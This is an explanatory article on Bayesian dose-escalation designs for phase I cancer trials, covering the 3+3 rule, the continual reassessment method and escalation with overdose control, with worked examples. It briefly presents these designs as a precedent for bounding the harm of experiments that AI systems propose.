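# Bayesian dose-escalation trials as a precedent for limiting harm in experiments

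## What does a dose-escalation trial have to decide?

A phase I cancer trial is usually the first study in which people receive a new cancer drug or a new combination of drugs. Its main purpose is to find a dose that later trials can use. In a procedure called dose escalation, doctors give a low dose to the first few patients, watch them for a fixed period, and then decide whether the next patients should get more, less or the same. Most trials use the 3+3 design, a simple counting rule from the 1970s, to make this decision. Since 1990, some have instead used a Bayesian statistical model, which statisticians update as results come in. Since 1998, some have also ruled out any dose for which the model gives too high a probability of excessive toxicity.

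These trials interest people who want to limit the harm from experiments that AI systems propose, because a formal rule determines, under uncertainty, which experiment doctors may run on people next. One proposal for AI would reject an experiment whenever the cautious harm bound, an upper estimate of its probability of harm, is too high. The resemblance is structural. Cui (2026), in the statistics textbook *The Statistical Compass*, treats both dose finding and the autonomous laboratory as sequential designs, in which the results so far determine the next step. Dose finding has the longer record, with more than thirty years of model-based designs.

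### Who takes part, and why the first doses are low

Phase I cancer trials are small and have no comparison group. According to *Dose Escalation Methods in Phase I Cancer Clinical Trials* (Le Tourneau, Lee and Siu, 2009), they typically enrol people who are in fairly good general condition but whose cancer has progressed despite standard treatment. *Clinical outcome and prognostic factors for Asian patients* describes 414 patients in 40 phase I studies at a cancer centre in Singapore. Of these patients, 47% had already had at least three lines of treatment, half lived less than about ten months, and 17% died within 90 days.

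Participants' own chance of benefit has historically been poor. Naoko Takebe of the US National Cancer Institute, interviewed by Reynolds in *Changing the Perception of Early-Phase Cancer Clinical Trials*, put past tumour response rates at about 4% to 5%. Her team found that over two decades of trials sponsored by the institute, the number of participants whose tumours shrank or disappeared nearly doubled, while the risk of death from the treatment stayed below 1%. About 70% of those trials tested drug combinations, often of drugs that people had already taken separately, so the figures are a weaker guide to a drug's first trial in humans.

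For an untried drug, the evidence on toxicity comes from animals. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes a common way to set the starting dose for people in its *S9 Nonclinical Evaluation for Anticancer Pharmaceuticals* (2010). The starting dose is one tenth of the dose that is severely toxic to 10% of rodents, usually after scaling for body surface area. If rodents are a poor model for the drug, it is one sixth of the highest dose that caused no death and no life-threatening or irreversible harm in another species. The starting dose should be reasonably safe and still have some pharmacological effect.

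Under the same guidance, the highest dose tested in animals does not generally limit the dose given to patients with cancer. Investigators therefore use animal studies to set the lowest dose in the range, and find the upper limit by treating patients in the trial.

### What the trial is looking for

Before the trial starts, its protocol lists the side effects that will count as unacceptable, called dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs). Doctors record, as a yes or no, whether each patient has a DLT within a fixed period, typically the first cycle of treatment. Most protocols count side effects of grade 3 or higher on a standard scale of adverse events that runs from 1 (mild) to 5 (death).

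The investigators also have to set the target toxicity rate, θ, which is the share of patients with a DLT that they will accept at the dose they seek. Le Tourneau and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 33%, and *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019) mentions trials with targets as high as 40%. The reasoning for seeking a dose that seriously harms, for example, one patient in four comes from cytotoxic chemotherapy, which poisons cells. Its effect on the tumour generally rises with the dose, and so does its toxicity, so a dose that harms nobody probably does little to the cancer either.

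A statistical model requires an exact definition of the maximum tolerated dose (MTD), which is the dose at which the probability of a DLT equals the target toxicity rate. Clinicians have used the term more loosely. Le Tourneau and colleagues point out that American trials have applied it to the highest dose at which no more than 33% of patients had a DLT. European and Japanese trials have applied it to the lowest dose at which at least 33% did, which is a dose patients do not tolerate by the same 33% standard.

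Doctors choose from a dose ladder, a fixed and ordered list of doses, and treat patients in cohorts, small groups who receive the same dose. In a review of 197 trials that Wheeler and colleagues cite, the median ladder had five rungs. Traditionally, the percentage increases shrink up the ladder, from 100% to 67%, 50%, 40% and then about a third. Starting from 10 mg, that gives roughly 20, 33, 50, 70 and 93 mg. The true MTD can easily fall between two rungs or outside the ladder's range.

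The maximum tolerated dose (MTD) is also not always the best dose. For targeted drugs, which act on particular molecules in the tumour, more toxicity does not necessarily mean more benefit. The FDA's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), says that other ways of choosing a dose may suit these drugs better. Many trials also never find an MTD. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* (Li, Zhou and Yan, 2024) reviewed trials published from 2020 to 2022 and found that 48% of those that escalated doses did not reach one.

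### Every dose is a treatment and an experiment

Each patient in the trial hopes to benefit from the drug and also provides data about it. A dose that is too high can injure the patient, while one that is too low leaves a serious illness in effect untreated and yields little information. For example, if the probability of a DLT at the lowest dose is 2%, three patients will all avoid one 94% of the time. If the probability is 5%, they will still all avoid one 86% of the time. Seeing no DLTs in three patients therefore hardly distinguishes the two cases, and it is even less help in finding where the dangerous doses begin.

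Bartroff and Lai (2011), in *Incorporating Individual and Collective Ethics into Phase I Cancer Trial Designs*, describe this as a conflict between individual ethics, which concern the patient being treated now, and collective ethics, which concern everyone who comes later. They write the whole trial as one quantity to minimise:

$$E\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(\eta, x_i) + g(\hat{\eta}_n, \eta)\right]$$

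Here η is the true, unknown MTD, and $x_i$ is the dose given to patient *i*. The function *h* measures the loss to that patient from a dose that misses the MTD, and *g* measures the loss from ending the trial with a wrong estimate, $\hat{\eta}_n$. The expectation *E* averages over the investigators' beliefs before the trial. If only the current patient mattered, investigators would always give their best guess at the MTD. But that guess is not always the most informative dose, and a dose that improves the estimate can lead to better doses for later patients.

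Planning every future dose in this way quickly becomes too hard to compute, so Bartroff and Lai propose a shortcut. They choose the next dose to minimize the current patient's expected loss plus λ times the expected loss of a single later patient, who stands in for all the others. The weight λ can be larger than 1. It expresses how much risk one sick person should bear for the benefit of others, so no experiment can supply its value. Simpler designs have no λ, but they still balance the current patient's interests against those of later patients, usually implicitly. Cui calls a phase I design "an ethical policy for learning under danger", which seems right.

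A mistake in choosing the dose also affects later research, because the recommended dose goes into phase II, where doctors test whether the drug works. If the dose is too low, an effective drug may look useless, and if it is too high, it harms a larger group of patients.

### The 3+3 design

Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013), in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, trace the 3+3 design to a clinical pharmacology course held in Brussels in May 1972. In its basic form it works like this:

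1. Treat three patients at the lowest dose on the ladder.
2. If none of them has a DLT, treat the next three patients one rung higher.
3. If exactly one has a DLT, treat three more at the same dose. If none of these three has a DLT, so that the total is one in six, go up a rung.
4. If two or more patients at a dose have a DLT, whether among three or among six, stop. The dose one rung below becomes the MTD.

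Some versions step down instead of stopping, or insist on six patients at the dose below before they accept it.

Because the rule is so simple, its behaviour follows exactly from the true toxicity of each dose. If the probability of a DLT at some dose is *p*, the probability that the trial moves up from it is

$$(1-p)^3 + 3p(1-p)^5$$

The first term is the chance that none of three patients has a DLT. The second is the chance that one of the first three has a DLT and none of the next three does. *AplusB* (Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander, 2016), a paper on software for such calculations, uses an example with four increasing doses whose true DLT probabilities are 5%, 10%, 33% and 60%. The formula gives the following results for these doses.

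| Dose level | True probability of a DLT | Chance of passing this dose, once there | Chance that the trial names it as the MTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 97% | 9% |
| 2 | 10% | 91% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 43% | 35% |
| 4 | 60% | 8% | 3% |

In the remaining 3% of trials, even the lowest dose fails and no dose is selected. If the doctors wanted a dose with a DLT rate of about a third, level 3 is the right choice, but the design selects it in only about one trial in three. In half of the trials, it selects a dose with a DLT rate of 10%. The design also does not reliably protect patients from toxic doses, since about 38% of these trials treat patients at level 4, where most patients will have a DLT.

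One problem with the rule is that it has no place for a target toxicity rate, so a team that would accept 20% and a team that would accept 35% get the same instructions. The target implied by its results is lower than the 33% that people, including Bartroff and Lai, have often read into it. The chance of moving up a dose is one half when the DLT probability is 29.7%, and Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander prove that, in the version without stepping down, the dose most likely to be selected has a true DLT probability no higher than 29.7%. In their example, the average over the selected doses is 19%. *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics* likewise puts the implied target at about 20%, within a range of roughly 17% to 26%.

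The design is also slow. It moves up one dose level at a time and treats at least three patients at each, so if the MTD is the tenth level, at least 27 people receive lower doses first. Le Tourneau and colleagues looked at the first human trials of drugs that later won FDA approval for solid tumours. Of the 21 that used the traditional 3+3 design, more than half tested six or more dose levels. The imatinib trial tested 14 levels in 83 patients.

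The rule also looks only at patients on the current dose, often just the latest cohort, and ignores everything doctors have learned at other doses. Three or six patients are too few to estimate the DLT rate precisely. Jaki and colleagues calculate that after one DLT in three patients, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.8% to 90.6%. After two in six, it still runs from 4.3% to 77.7%.

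Even so, the 3+3 design remains the usual choice. Li and colleagues found it in about 74% of the trials they reviewed, down from the 97% that Jaki and colleagues report for 2007 and 2008. It needs no statistician during the trial, any doctor can check its decisions by counting, and Le Tourneau and colleagues list safety among its advantages. Li and colleagues conclude that it has worked well in practice, but they counted which designs trials used and how many patients had DLTs, and these counts don't show whether the trials picked the right dose.

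### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The main alternative keeps all the results and combines them using Bayes' theorem. The investigators begin with a prior, a set of probabilities expressing their beliefs about the drug's toxicity before the trial. It may draw on animal studies, earlier trials or clinical opinion. The likelihood is how probable the observed results would be if a given hypothesis about the toxicity were true. The investigators multiply the prior probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood, then rescale the products to add up to 100%. This gives the posterior, the probabilities they should now assign to the hypotheses. When the next patients' results arrive, this posterior serves as the new prior.

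Take a single dose and suppose, to keep the sums short, that only two hypotheses are possible: the probability of a DLT is either 20% (acceptable) or 50% (far too high). The prior gives each a probability of 50%. Three patients receive the dose and none has a DLT. The likelihood of that is 0.8³ = 0.512 under the first hypothesis and 0.5³ = 0.125 under the second. The posterior probability that the dose is acceptable is therefore

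$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.512}{0.5 \times 0.512 + 0.5 \times 0.125} \approx 0.80$$

With two DLTs among the three patients, the same calculation would give about 20%. With exactly one, it gives 51%, almost the same as the starting probability, because one DLT in three is almost equally likely at either rate (0.384 against 0.375). The 3+3 design also requires more patients after one DLT in three, so the two approaches agree in this case.

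They differ in how they use prior beliefs. If the investigators had started out 80% confident that the dose was acceptable, one DLT in three patients would have left them at 80%. With so few patients, the prior can strongly influence the decision, which is useful when it rests on good evidence and dangerous when it doesn't.

In a real trial, each hypothesis has to cover all the doses. It is a curve that gives the probability of a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) at every dose, and that probability rises with the dose. A DLT at the second dose therefore also raises the estimated risk at the third and fourth, even if nobody has received those doses yet. The continual reassessment method uses these estimates to pick the dose whose estimated DLT rate is closest to the target. An overdose cap uses the same posterior to add up the probability of all the curves on which a dose is too toxic, and forbids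 the dose if the total is too large.

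## How does the continual reassessment method choose the next dose?

O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher introduced the first of these model-based designs in *Continual reassessment method* (1990). They wanted to reconcile dose-finding experiments with the ethical demands of established medical practice. They argued that the overall shape of the dose-toxicity curve is of little interest in a phase I trial, and that investigators need to find the dose with the target toxicity rate while treating patients at their best current estimate of it.

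In *Continual Reassessment and Related Dose-Finding Designs*, O'Quigley and Conaway (2010) complained that the standard designs give more people than necessary a wrong dose, usually one too low to help them. Under the continual reassessment method (CRM), each patient gets the dose that the investigators would name as the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) if the trial had ended just before that patient joined. In Bartroff and Lai's terms, this method gives later patients a weight λ of zero. Later patients still benefit, but only because treating people near the MTD also produces information about it.

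### A family of curves with one unknown

Before the trial, the investigators write down a guess, $a_j$, for the probability of a DLT at each dose *j*. Statisticians call this list of guesses the skeleton. The most common version of the CRM, the power model, then assumes that the true probabilities are

$$p_j = a_j^{\exp(a)}$$

where *a*, without a subscript, is the only unknown. The exponent exp(*a*) is always positive, so each $p_j$ stays between 0 and 1 and higher doses stay more toxic than lower ones. If *a* is 0, the exponent is 1 and the guesses are exactly right. A positive *a* makes every dose safer than the investigators guessed, and a negative one makes every dose more toxic.

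*Continual Reassessment Method*, Brock's guide to software for these designs, uses a textbook example with five doses and a target toxicity rate of 25%. The table shows the example's guesses raised to each of three exponents.

| Dose | Prior guess (exponent 1) | Safer drug (exponent 2) | More toxic drug (exponent ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.3% | 22% |
| 2 | 12% | 1% | 35% |
| 3 | 25% | 6% | 50% |
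| 4 | 40% | 16% | 63% |
| 5 | 55% | 30% | 74% |

The dose with a toxicity risk closest to 25% is dose 3 if the guesses are right, dose 5 if the drug is safer than guessed, and dose 1 if it is more toxic. The calculation represents each dose by its guessed risk, not by its amount in milligrams.

With a single unknown, the whole curve moves up or down together, so the model cannot represent a drug that is safer than expected at dose 1 and more toxic than expected at dose 5. O'Quigley and his co-authors accepted this from the start, because the model only has to be roughly right near the MTD. Brock's guide gives some idea of how much the choice of formula matters. It fits several versions of the model to the same five imaginary patients, one of whom had a DLT at dose 5. The estimated DLT risk runs from 18% to 24% at dose 4, the dose closest to the target, and from 33% to 42% at dose 5, where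 the highest estimate comes from a model with two unknowns.

The guesses can come from earlier studies, clinical opinion or a calibration procedure that spaces them so that the design performs well. James, Symeonides and colleagues (2021) note in *Assessment of various continual reassessment method models* that there is limited guidance on choosing them. In earlier work, they had replayed one finished trial with six skeletons, and each version gave fewer patients a toxic or needlessly low dose than the 3+3 design did. This is reassuring, but it is only one trial. Investigators can also hedge by combining skeletons. The prostate cancer trial in *A phase I study of docetaxel plus synthetic lycopene*, which had three doses and a target of 20%, combined two skeletons according to how well each fitted the data. One assigned 20% to the highest dose (5%, 10%, 20%) and the other assigned it to the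 middle dose (8%, 20%, 40%).

The Bayesian version also needs a prior for *a*, usually a bell curve centred on 0. Its variance sets how firmly the investigators hold to their guesses. Braun (2014), in *The current design of oncology phase I clinical trials*, warns that too large a variance makes the early dose choices unstable, while too small a variance lets the guesses outweigh the data. The Viola trial, which tested a drug combination in people whose leukaemia had returned after a transplant, used a variance of 0.75, according to *Combination Lenalidomide and Azacitidine*. With that variance, the exponent has a 95% chance of lying between about 0.18 and 5.5. For a dose with a guess of 20%, the true rate could then be anywhere from 0.02% to 74%. The skeleton therefore constrains how the doses compare with one another much more than it constrains how toxic the drug is.

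### From one cohort to the next

Once the investigators have a skeleton, a prior and a target toxicity rate θ, the trial runs as a loop:

1. Treat one patient, or a small cohort, at the current dose.
2. Record whether each of them has a DLT.
3. Use Bayes' theorem to update the probability of every value of *a*, and so of every curve.
4. For each dose, average the toxicity over all the curves, giving each curve its posterior probability as its weight.
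5. Give the next cohort the dose whose average is closest to θ.
6. Repeat until the planned number of patients have taken part or a stopping rule applies. The dose that the next patient would have received is the MTD.

In symbols, steps 4 and 5 are

$$\hat{p}_j = \int a_j^{\exp(a)}\, f(a \mid \text{data})\, da, \qquad \text{next dose} = \arg\min_j \left|\hat{p}_j - \theta\right|$$

where *f* is the posterior for *a*, and "arg min" means the dose *j* that makes the difference smallest. The 1990 version took a shortcut. It averaged the unknown parameter first and then read the toxicities off that one average curve, which saved computing time. It also wrote the exponent as a single positive number instead of exp(*a*), and it gave the first patient the dose whose guess was closest to the target.

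### The three-curve example

The power model contains infinitely many curves, so a computer has to do the averaging. With only three curves, the same steps can be done by hand. Suppose a drug has four possible doses and the investigators consider three hypotheses about its toxicity, each with a prior probability of one third. The target probability of toxicity is 0.30.

| Curve | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 |
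|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Middle | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Harsh | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Dose 4 is closest to the target if the mild curve is true, and dose 3 is closest if the middle curve is true. If the harsh curve is true, dose 1 is as far below the target as dose 2 is above it.

Three patients receive dose 1 and none has a DLT. The likelihood of this is 0.95³ = 0.857 under the mild curve, 0.90³ = 0.729 under the middle curve and 0.80³ = 0.512 under the harsh one. Because the priors are equal, dividing each likelihood by their sum, 2.098, gives the posterior:

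- mild: 0.409
- middle: 0.347
- harsh: 0.244

The average toxicity at dose 3 is then

$$0.409 \times 0.15 + 0.347 \times 0.35 + 0.244 \times 0.60 \approx 0.33$$

The same sum gives 0.10 at dose 1, 0.21 at dose 2 and 0.47 at dose 4. Dose 3's estimate of 0.33 is the closest to the target of 0.30, so the next cohort gets dose 3 and nobody receives dose 2.

The harsh curve still has almost a one in four chance of being true, and if it is, 60% of patients at dose 3 will have a DLT. The middle curve also puts dose 3 slightly above the target, so the probability that dose 3 is more toxic than the target is 0.347 + 0.244, or 59%. The CRM never uses this number. **The basic CRM aims for a target toxicity rate and puts no cap on the probability of an overdose.** So Brock's software lists every dose as admissible, whatever the data, unless the user adds a separate safety rule.

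Wheeler and colleagues mention a more conservative rule, which picks the dose whose estimated toxicity is closest to the target without exceeding it. In the example, that is dose 2, with an average toxicity of 0.21. This rule still limits only the average, and an average of 0.21 can come from a dose known to be fairly safe or, as here, from one that is probably safe but has a 24% chance of harming 40% of patients.

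### The rules that statisticians added in the 1990s

The first prominent criticism of the CRM came from simulations. *A comparison of two phase I trial designs* (Korn, Midthune and colleagues, 1994) found that the CRM would treat more patients at very high doses than the standard design and that its trials would take longer. *Another look at two phase I clinical trial designs* (1999) replied that those simulations had used a modified version of the method. It reran the same three dose-toxicity situations with the CRM as its inventors had defined it, and found the opposite on both counts. The dispute shows that the results depend heavily on the details of the design, so saying only that a trial used "the CRM" is a poor description of what happened in it. By 1999, statisticians had proposed several changes to make the method more cautious.

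In the 1990 version of the method, the first patient gets the dose that the investigators guess is the MTD. Many later trials start lower, often at the lowest dose. In the Viola trial, the investigators guessed that the MTD was the fourth of seven doses and began at the third.

In 1995, Goodman and colleagues proposed another change, a ban on skipping doses. The trial may go up by only one dose level at a time, even when the model recommends a bigger increase. A leukaemia trial that Wheeler and colleagues describe shows why doctors want such a rule. It had five doses, from 0.5 to 6 mg per square metre of body surface a day, and a target DLT rate of 33%. None of the first three patients, who received 0.5 mg, had a DLT. The model then recommended the top dose, which was twelve times what anyone in the trial had received and had a prior estimated DLT rate of 50%. The investigators were uncomfortable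 with that and gave 3 mg instead. They eventually chose 5 mg as the MTD, after four of twelve patients had DLTs at that dose.

In the three-curve example, a ban on skipping doses sends the second cohort to dose 2. If none of those three patients has a DLT, the next cohort goes up to dose 3. If one does, the averages become 0.23 at dose 2 and 0.37 at dose 3, and the trial narrowly stays at dose 2. It would stay there even if all three had a DLT, because the harshest curve has a toxicity of only 0.40 at dose 2. The average can't rise above that, and dose 1 then looks too mild. This happens because the example has only three curves. The power model includes curves on which almost every patient has a DLT at every dose, so enough bad results will bring the dose down. With either model, though, the calculation is limited to the curves that the investigators have supplied.

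Investigators also began to treat patients in cohorts, typically of three, instead of reassessing the dose after every patient as in the original method. Cohorts shorten the trial because doctors don't have to observe each patient in turn, but up to three people may receive a dose before anyone learns how it affected the first. Wheeler and colleagues say that cohorts of one perform better statistically, and that regulators may require doctors to observe the first patient in a cohort before treating the rest.

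These precautions can interfere with each other. *Stochastic Approximation and Modern Model-Based Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (Cheung, 2010) sets out an ethical principle called coherence: the dose should never go up right after a patient has a DLT, or down right after a patient has none. The one-stage Bayesian CRM provably meets this principle when the trial starts at the estimated MTD, but may not when it starts lower. Suppose a single patient in the three-curve example receives dose 1 and has a DLT. The posterior shifts towards the harsh curve, and the average toxicity at dose 2 becomes exactly 0.30, so the next patient would get a higher dose straight after a DLT. The model had favoured doses 2 and 3 from the beginning, and one DLT was not enough to bring the estimate down to dose 1. *Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs* (Oron and Hoff, 2018) describes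 a real trial in which something similar happened. In 1994 Faries had already suggested forbidding any increase after a DLT, whatever the model recommends.

Another variant uses no prior for *a* and estimates it by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the observed results most probable. This needs at least one patient with a DLT and one without, so the trial follows a simple escalation rule until the first DLT and then uses the model. O'Quigley and Conaway give a simulated example with six doses, a target of 20%, and a guess that dose 3 was the MTD. None of the three patients at dose 1 or the three at dose 2 had a DLT, but two of the three at dose 3 did. The model then estimated the toxicity of dose 2 at 15% and of dose 3 at 32%. The tenth patient and all later ones got dose 2. After 16 patients, the estimate for dose 2 was 21%, with a 90% confidence interval from 7% to 39%.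 The true value was 22%.

A two-stage trial can move through many dose levels quickly. Wheeler and colleagues describe a trial of the drug rViscumin in which each of the first ten patients received a different dose, from 10 up to 3,200 nanograms per kilogram, and none had a moderate side effect or a DLT. The trial began using the model to choose doses when the eleventh patient had a DLT.

Finally, many trials include a rule to stop if even the lowest dose looks too toxic. It has the form

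$$\Pr(p_1 > \theta \mid \text{data}) > 0.95$$

where the threshold of 0.95 is one strict choice. Wheeler and colleagues suggest stopping at a high probability such as 90%. The lycopene trial used 85%, and Brock's guide has an example with 80% and a target of 30%, in which four DLTs among six patients at the lowest dose end the trial. The designers of the Viola trial set their rule by working through possible results and asking the clinicians when they would want to stop. They settled on a 72% probability that the DLT rate at the lowest dose was at least 10% above the target.

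This optional rule limits a probability, but only for the lowest dose. It stops a trial of a drug that is too toxic at every dose, but doesn't affect whether the next cohort gets dose 2 or dose 3. It could never apply in the three-curve example, because even the harsh curve gives dose 1 a toxicity probability of 0.20, which is below the target.

### Would a long enough trial find the right dose?

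A design converges to the MTD if, from some point on, every patient would receive the MTD. Cheung notes that this matters ethically as well as statistically, because those patients would get the right dose. Convergence would follow from standard theory if the true curve belonged to the model's family, but the curve almost never does, since adjusting one unknown can't match the true toxicity at every dose.

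In 1996 Shen and O'Quigley proved that the maximum-likelihood version can converge even when the model is wrong. Chen and Mozgunov (2024) restate the assumptions in *Design specification of Partial Ordering Continual Reassessment Method based on consistency conditions*. True toxicity must rise with every dose, and one dose must have exactly the target rate. The model must meet some technical conditions, which the usual formulas are meant to satisfy. It must also fit well enough to meet a much more demanding condition. For each dose, the model's family includes a curve that passes through that dose's true toxicity, and on every one of these curves, the dose with toxicity closest to the target must be the true MTD.

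The five-dose skeleton from Brock's guide shows how this can fail. The target is 25%, and the guesses for doses 3 and 4 are 25% and 40%. Suppose the guess for dose 3 is correct, making it the MTD, but the true toxicity of dose 4 is only 30%. If early results take the trial to dose 4 and keep it there, the observed DLT rate will eventually settle at 30%. The only curve in the family that passes through 30% at dose 4 gives dose 3 a toxicity of 16%. Dose 4 is then 5 percentage points from the target, while dose 3 appears to be 9 points away. The trial therefore stays at dose 4 and collects no data on dose 3 that could correct the false 16% estimate.

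A second unknown would allow a curve to pass through both true values. O'Quigley and Conaway object that once all patients receive the same dose, their results can determine only one number, which is not enough to estimate both unknowns. Oron and Hoff add that nobody had proved convergence for a misspecified model with several unknowns.

Only 1.7% of the five-dose toxicity curves and 0.8% of the ten-dose curves generated for *Convergence of Nonparametric Long-Memory Dose-Finding Designs* (Oron, Azriel and Hoff, 2009) met the demanding condition. The paper used 2,500 random but fairly realistic curves for each ladder length, a target of 30%, and a common kind of skeleton, in which the guesses grow by a roughly constant factor.

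Cheung and Chappell proposed a looser condition in 2002. It considers, for each dose, the model's curve that passes through that dose's true toxicity. On the MTD's curve, the MTD must be the dose closest to the target. On the curve for any dose below the MTD, a higher dose must be closest, and on the curve for any dose above it, a lower dose must be closest. Results at a wrong dose then push the trial back towards the MTD. Oron and colleagues found that another 25% of their random five-dose curves and 44% of their ten-dose curves satisfied this condition. They still regarded the claim that it guarantees convergence as an unproved conjecture, whereas Chen and Mozgunov now state it as a sufficient condition. Even under the looser condition, most of the random curves had no guarantee of convergence. More than half of the five-dose curves had at least two doses at which a trial could settle permanently,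 as in the example above.

A trial that settles on the wrong dose may still come close to the target. In the example, the patients end up with a 30% risk instead of the intended 25%. A weaker guarantee therefore uses an indifference interval, a range of toxicity around the target that investigators will accept, such as 20% to 30%. Lee and Cheung devised a way to choose the skeleton from such an interval. According to Oron and Hoff, Azriel later proved that a trial with a skeleton of this kind will in the long run stay at doses whose toxicity falls inside the interval. This seems to be the most that investigators should expect from the CRM without strong assumptions about the drug.

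These results all concern an endless trial, but real trials have perhaps 10 to 40 patients. The error in an estimated DLT rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of patients. If 20 people receive a dose with a true rate of 30%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, and halving it would take 80 people. Settling on one dose therefore doesn't show that it is the MTD, as Oron and Hoff stress. In small trials, the first few results can also have a large influence.

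Cheung shows that dropping the curve and estimating each dose mainly from its own results can be worse than using a curve that doesn't fit. Suppose the target is 20% and patients are treated in cohorts of two. The first two patients, at dose 1, have no DLT, and then one of two patients at dose 2 has one. The estimate for dose 2 is now 50%, so the trial returns to dose 1. The estimate for dose 2 never falls, however many patients then do well at dose 1, so the trial never goes back. If dose 2 is the MTD, with a true rate of 20%, the chance of getting stuck in this way is at least 36%. With a shared curve, good results at dose 1 also lower the estimate for dose 2, so the trial can return to it.

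Oron and Hoff report a more general limit. Azriel and colleagues proved that no design that always gives the next patient the current best estimate of the MTD can guarantee convergence for every possible toxicity curve. In *Are adaptive allocation designs beneficial for improving power in binary response trials?* (2011), Azriel and co-authors point out that investigators can instead identify the MTD reliably in the long run with trials that end up dividing patients between two neighbouring doses. But some patients then keep receiving a dose that the investigators believe is wrong, for the sake of the estimate, which the CRM's inventors had set out to avoid.

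## How does a trial design cap the probability of an overdose?

Escalation with overdose control (EWOC) deliberately gives patients less than the current best estimate of the maximum tolerated dose (MTD), unlike the continual reassessment method (CRM). Babb, Rogatko and Zacks (1998), in *Cancer phase I clinical trials*, designed EWOC to approach the MTD as fast as possible while keeping the predicted proportion of overdosed patients within a set limit. An overdose here is any dose above the MTD, whether or not the patient has a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT).

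The limit on the probability of an overdose is called the feasibility bound, α, and is commonly set at 25%. Before each patient is treated, escalation with overdose control (EWOC) uses the posterior to find the dose that has exactly this probability of being an overdose.

### A curve described by two familiar numbers

EWOC usually assumes a logistic curve, which rises in an S shape from 0 towards 1:

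$$P(\text{DLT at dose } x) = \frac{e^{\beta_0 + \beta_1 x}}{1 + e^{\beta_0 + \beta_1 x}}$$

Few doctors could state a prior belief about β₀ or β₁. Babb and his co-authors therefore rewrote the model in terms of two other unknowns, the MTD itself (γ) and the probability of a DLT at the lowest dose (ρ₀). Nothing is lost, because two points fix a logistic curve. On the logit scale, where a probability *p* becomes log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the curve is a straight line that passes through ρ₀ at the lowest dose and through the target toxicity rate θ at the MTD:

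$$\text{logit}\,p(x) = \text{logit}\,\rho_0 + \frac{x - x_{\min}}{\gamma - x_{\min}}\,(\text{logit}\,\theta - \text{logit}\,\rho_0)$$

*Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials* (Tighiouart and Rogatko, 2010) describes a trial of the drug R115777 that began in Philadelphia in 1999. Doses could range from 60 to 600 mg per square metre of body surface, and the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) was defined as the dose at which one third of patients would have a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT). If the DLT rate were 5% at the lowest dose and the MTD were 300 mg, the formula would give a rate of 16% at 200 mg and 56% at 400 mg. Because the formula treats both the rate at the lowest dose and the MTD as unknown, the curve's height and steepness can vary independently, which the one-parameter continual reassessment method (CRM) doesn't allow.

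The investigators in that trial started with flat priors. They treated every value of ρ₀ between 0 and one third as equally likely, and every MTD between 60 and 600 mg as well. After each result, a computer updates the joint probability of the two unknowns and then averages over ρ₀, leaving a posterior distribution for the MTD alone. If $H_n(x)$ is the posterior probability, after *n* patients, that the MTD is no higher than *x*, the next dose is

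$$x_{n+1} = H_n^{-1}(\alpha)$$

The chosen dose is the α-quantile of the posterior distribution of the maximum tolerated dose (MTD). With α at 25%, the posterior probability that the chosen dose exceeds the MTD is 25%.

The first patient gets the lowest dose. If that patient has no DLT, the result gives information about ρ₀ but none about the MTD, so the MTD's distribution stays flat. The second dose is then a fraction α of the way up the range. The Philadelphia trial started with α at 30%, which puts the second dose at 222 mg, 3.7 times the first. *Toxicity-dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach* (Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander, 2017) uses a different trial as its example, of 5-fluorouracil with a range of 140 to 425 mg per square metre. A flat prior and a 25% bound give a second dose of 211 mg per square metre, about 1.5 times the first. Most of the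 difference between these two steps comes from the ranges the investigators set beforehand, and very little from the bound. The same paper acknowledges that clinicians may well find such a second dose too high.

The flat priors also assume that the lowest dose isn't too toxic, since ρ₀ can't exceed the target and the MTD can't lie below the range. No matter how many patients have DLTs at the lowest dose, this version of the model assigns zero probability to that dose being an overdose. Investigators therefore need a separate rule for it, and Tighiouart and Rogatko recommend stopping the trial if the first patient has a DLT.

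The calculated dose will usually fall between two of the trial's preset dose levels. *Comparison between continuous and discrete doses using Escalation With Overdose Control* (2017) describes rounding down, which prioritizes safety, and rounding to the nearest level, which explores more of the levels. If the calculated dose is 230 mg and the levels are 200 and 250 mg, rounding down gives 200 mg, which respects the bound. Rounding to the nearest level gives 250 mg, which has more than an α probability of being an overdose. Two trials can therefore both be reported as "EWOC with α = 25%" even if only one enforces the 25% limit.

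### How much worse is an overdose than an underdose?

A bound of 25% may look arbitrary, but it corresponds to a definite judgement about costs. Suppose a dose *x* below the MTD costs α for every milligram it falls short, and a dose above the MTD costs 1 − α for every milligram of excess:

$$\ell(x, \gamma) = \begin{cases} \alpha\,(\gamma - x) & \text{if } x \le \gamma \\ (1-\alpha)\,(x - \gamma) & \text{if } x > \gamma \end{cases}$$

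Now consider raising the dose by one very small step. If the dose is already above the MTD, which has probability *H*(*x*), the step adds 1 − α per milligram to the loss. Otherwise it saves α per milligram. The expected change is

$$(1-\alpha)\,H(x) - \alpha\,(1 - H(x)) = H(x) - \alpha$$

Raising the dose reduces the expected loss until *H*(*x*) reaches α, and increases it after that. The expected loss is therefore smallest at the dose where *H*(*x*) = α, which is the dose EWOC gives.

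**The method therefore penalizes an overdose (1 − α)/α times as heavily as an underdose of the same size.** The penalty is three times as heavy when α is 25% and nine times as heavy when α is 10%. At 50%, the penalties are equal and the dose is the median of the distribution. The Philadelphia trial raised α in small steps from 30% to 50% as results came in, so by the end it no longer treated overdoses as worse than underdoses. Tighiouart and Rogatko suggest that investigators might use the ratio to choose α. That seems a better way to start a discussion with clinicians than asking them for a quantile.

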